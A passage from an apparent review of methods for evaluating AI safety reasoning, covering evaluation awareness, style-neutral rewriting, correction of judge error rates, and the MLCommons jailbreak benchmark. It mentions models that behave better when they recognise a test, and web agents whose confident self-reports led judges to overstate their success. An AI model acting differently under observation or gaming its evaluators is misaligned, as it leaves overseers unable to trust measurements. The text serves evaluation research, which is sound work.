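In all of these comparisons, the model may be behaving well because it recognizes a test. To check, researchers can write each case in two versions, one with the ordinary clutter of real use and one that looks like a test. If reasoning improves behavior only in the second version, the gain may not extend to real users. This comparison works even when the reasoning trace is empty and has no written signs of recognition to count or edit.

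If a model recognizes both versions as tests, finding no difference between them proves little. The realistic version may also be harder for reasons unrelated to awareness. Ulurmak and Kurban argue that claims about evaluation awareness need explicit conditions, denominators and scoring rules. Results for Mythos 5 show why, because the model seemed far more aware of tests when researchers asked it afterwards than when they counted mentions of testing in its traces.

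### Judging answers without their style

A third model can rewrite all the answers in one plain style before a judge evaluates them. If the trained model's advantage disappears, the advantage probably came from surface style. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used this method to study judges that favor their own answers. When another model rewrote both sides' answers in a humorous style, the measured bias of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge fell from 8.4% to 5.9%. Some of the remaining bias may come from the answers' content.

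*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), the most careful test of rewriting, comes from a different field. It examines whether AI systems award different remedies for the same financial complaint depending on how it is written. Rewriting the complaints in one standard style cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its socioeconomic gap by 87%, but the same rewriting reversed two gaps in a second system. Because a common style can introduce a new bias, researchers should repeat the test with a second style.

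Rewriting an answer to change its tone can also remove harmful content. The rewriting model has usually had safety training, so it may drop a dangerous step or replace it with a warning. If this happens mostly to the comparison model's blunt answers, a real safety gain will seem to disappear. Even in the complaints, where nothing was dangerous, one AI auditor judged that 3.3% of the rewrites had changed a fact that mattered to the decision, and another put the figure at 11.7%.

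Priest checked for such losses by adding or weakening key facts in some complaints, then measuring whether the decisions still responded to those changes after rewriting. GPT-4o-mini kept 96% to 102% of its sensitivity to them. A safety study could do the same with pairs of answers that differ only in one essential harmful detail. The rewriting model also needs a rule for refusals. It should remove "I can't help with that" as a matter of style if the answer goes on to help, but keep it as content if the answer contains nothing else.

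The judge should not see the trace, or it may score the model higher for talking about policy. In *Gaming the Judge*, two web agents differed only in their instructions for reasoning. One described problems plainly, while the other wrote confidently and played them down. On 50 tasks they succeeded about equally often, but two judges overstated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points. Hiding the trace prevents this, but also hides harmful text a user could read there. Researchers should therefore score visible traces separately, with a different question.

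Where possible, a program should check the outcome, for example whether an agent sent a file or opened a forbidden record. Style doesn't affect such checks, but they can miss harm that nobody wrote a rule for. They can also measure something different from what a judge measures. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a program with a judge on whether agents' answers were grounded in evidence from their tools. The program called 20.9% of answers grounded and the judge only 6.4%. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 cases, but at those rates they would have agreed on about 75% by chance (kappa = 0.09).

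Experts need to judge harm that no program can check, such as whether chemical instructions would work, and they should not know which model wrote each answer. Because experts can label only a small share of the answers, most studies will still need an automated judge and an estimate of its errors.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly harmful answers that the judge labels harmful. *Specificity* is the share of harmless answers that it labels harmless. The rate that the judge reports combines correct detections with false alarms:

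observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978). The correction fails if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the judge then flags harmful and harmless answers at the same rate, and its labels carry no information about which answers are harmful.

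This invented example applies the correction to the developer's two models. The judge's specificity is 95% for both models, but its sensitivity is 90% for the comparison model's plain answers and 70% for the trained model's apologetic ones. This difference is realistic, since HarmBench's judge lost slightly more than 20 percentage points of sensitivity when Eiras and colleagues had unsafe answers retold as stories.

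| | Comparison model | Trained model, no real gain | Trained model, real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True harmful compliance | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Rate the judge reports | 30.5% | 24.5% | 18% |
| Corrected with the model's own sensitivity | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Corrected with 90% sensitivity for both | 30% | 22.9% | 15.3% |

In the middle column, training changed only the style, but the judge reports a gain of 6 percentage points. In the last column, harmful compliance fell by 10 points and the judge reports a fall of 12.5, which is 2.5 points too many. If the judge had 90% sensitivity for both models, it would have reported 22% for the trained model, a fall of only 8.5 points. The change in style therefore added 4 points to the reported fall, 1.5 of which offset the judge's usual tendency to understate differences.

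The last row shows why sensitivity must be estimated separately for each model. Applying the comparison model's sensitivity to both models increases the false gain from 6 points to about 7, and the result is more convincing because it looks adjusted for error.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with real data. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Raw labels from two judges put Gemma 12 to 13 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 22 to 33 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded the true difference. With separate error rates for each model, the estimates were no longer confidently wrong, but one interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, because the judges could barely tell Gemma's right answers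 from its wrong ones. A method that starts from the human labels and uses the judge's labels only to refine them got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead.

### How many human labels it takes

Estimating sensitivity and specificity requires answers that both people and the judge have labeled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the uncertainty of the corrected rate *t* as

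variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + t² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate among n test answers, q₀ is specificity and q₁ is sensitivity. People have labeled m₀ answers as harmless and m₁ as harmful. Adding test answers shrinks only the first term.

Suppose people label 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each model in the example. Even with unlimited test answers, the corrected difference between the models is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction. A real 10-point gain would be hard to distinguish from no gain. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many labels, or 800 in total.

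Finding 50 harmful answers also takes more than 50 labels, since researchers don't know in advance which answers are harmful. If they label 100 random answers from a model with 20% harmful compliance, they will find about 20. If the judge flagged 14 of those, its sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. Labeling only the answers the judge flagged doesn't help, because this leaves out the harmful answers it missed.

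*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows the correction in practice. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then repeatedly resampled both the papers and these error rates so that their confidence intervals reflected uncertainty in both. They stated their main assumption, that the error rates stay the same across all 65,704 pairs. In a study of safety reasoning, that assumption is often doubtful because the training changes how answers read.

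Many researchers skip the basic step of reporting uncertainty. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 papers on AI benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Running a judge on answers to harmless prompts is an easy first check of its specificity, because almost any answer it flags is a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues found that their judge for detecting successful jailbreaks flagged 61% to 70% of answers to plain harmless prompts, so they reported only refusal rates. This check can't replace human labels, because a judge may make different errors on evasive answers to harmful requests.

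### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has used part of this design. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful prompts to eight open models, first unaltered and then wrapped in known jailbreaks. They used the same standard, judge and reference model for both versions. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% for the unaltered prompts to 18.7% for the jailbreak versions. Because both versions contain the same requests, a difference in subject can't explain the rise.

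The grading gives each answer separate scores, from 0 to 2, for two qualities that a safe-or-unsafe label combines. *Legitimization* measures whether the answer treats the harmful behavior as acceptable, and *enablement* measures whether it gives practical help. An answer that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it scores 0 for legitimization and 2 for enablement, so the condemnation doesn't lower its enablement score.

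The final verdict still depends partly on surface style. For most kinds of harm, an answer counts as unsafe if it scores 2 for either legitimization or enablement. Suppose a model treats a harmful request as routine but gives only common knowledge, so its answer scores 2 for legitimization and 1 for enablement. If the model adds a sentence of condemnation, legitimization drops to 0 and the answer counts as safe, although the information is the same. A study of safety reasoning should therefore report enablement separately. However, reviewers agreed less on the separate scores than on the final verdict. Among nine reviewers of 40 answers, reliability was 0.88 for the verdict, 0.54 for legitimization and 0.63 for enablement. A single person labeled the rest of the 859 answers used to check the judge.

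Among those answers, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't be used to correct the benchmark's overall unsafe rates of 11.1% and 18.7%, because a judge with these error rates would flag about 37.9% of answers even if all of them were safe. Applying the correction gives impossible true rates of about −59% and −42%. For unaltered prompts about violent crime, the judge flagged only 3 of 192 answers (1.56%), where its measured error rate implies more than 70 false alarms. The labeled answers came from just 15 prompts under jailbreak attack and probably included far more borderline cases than the benchmark does.

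Maple and colleagues acknowledge that comparing each model with a reference cancels only the errors that all models share. They withheld each model's results for individual kinds of harm because they couldn't give reliable margins of error.

The benchmark's largest gap is that it has no harmless prompts in the same jailbreak formats as the harmful ones. Three models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have recognized the jailbreak format and refused whatever it contained, failed to understand the prompt, or given answers that the judge couldn't decode. Testing harmless requests in the same formats would help distinguish these explanations.

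The benchmark also doesn't compare models with reasoning on and off, swap reasoning traces, rewrite answers into a common style or check for evaluation awareness. Most of these omissions are reasonable because it was built to measure how well models resist known attacks. But if a model with safety reasoning scores better, the benchmark can't show whether the reasoning was responsible. For future versions, Maple and colleagues are considering separate tests for refusals triggered by a jailbreak's format and those triggered by the harmful request inside it.
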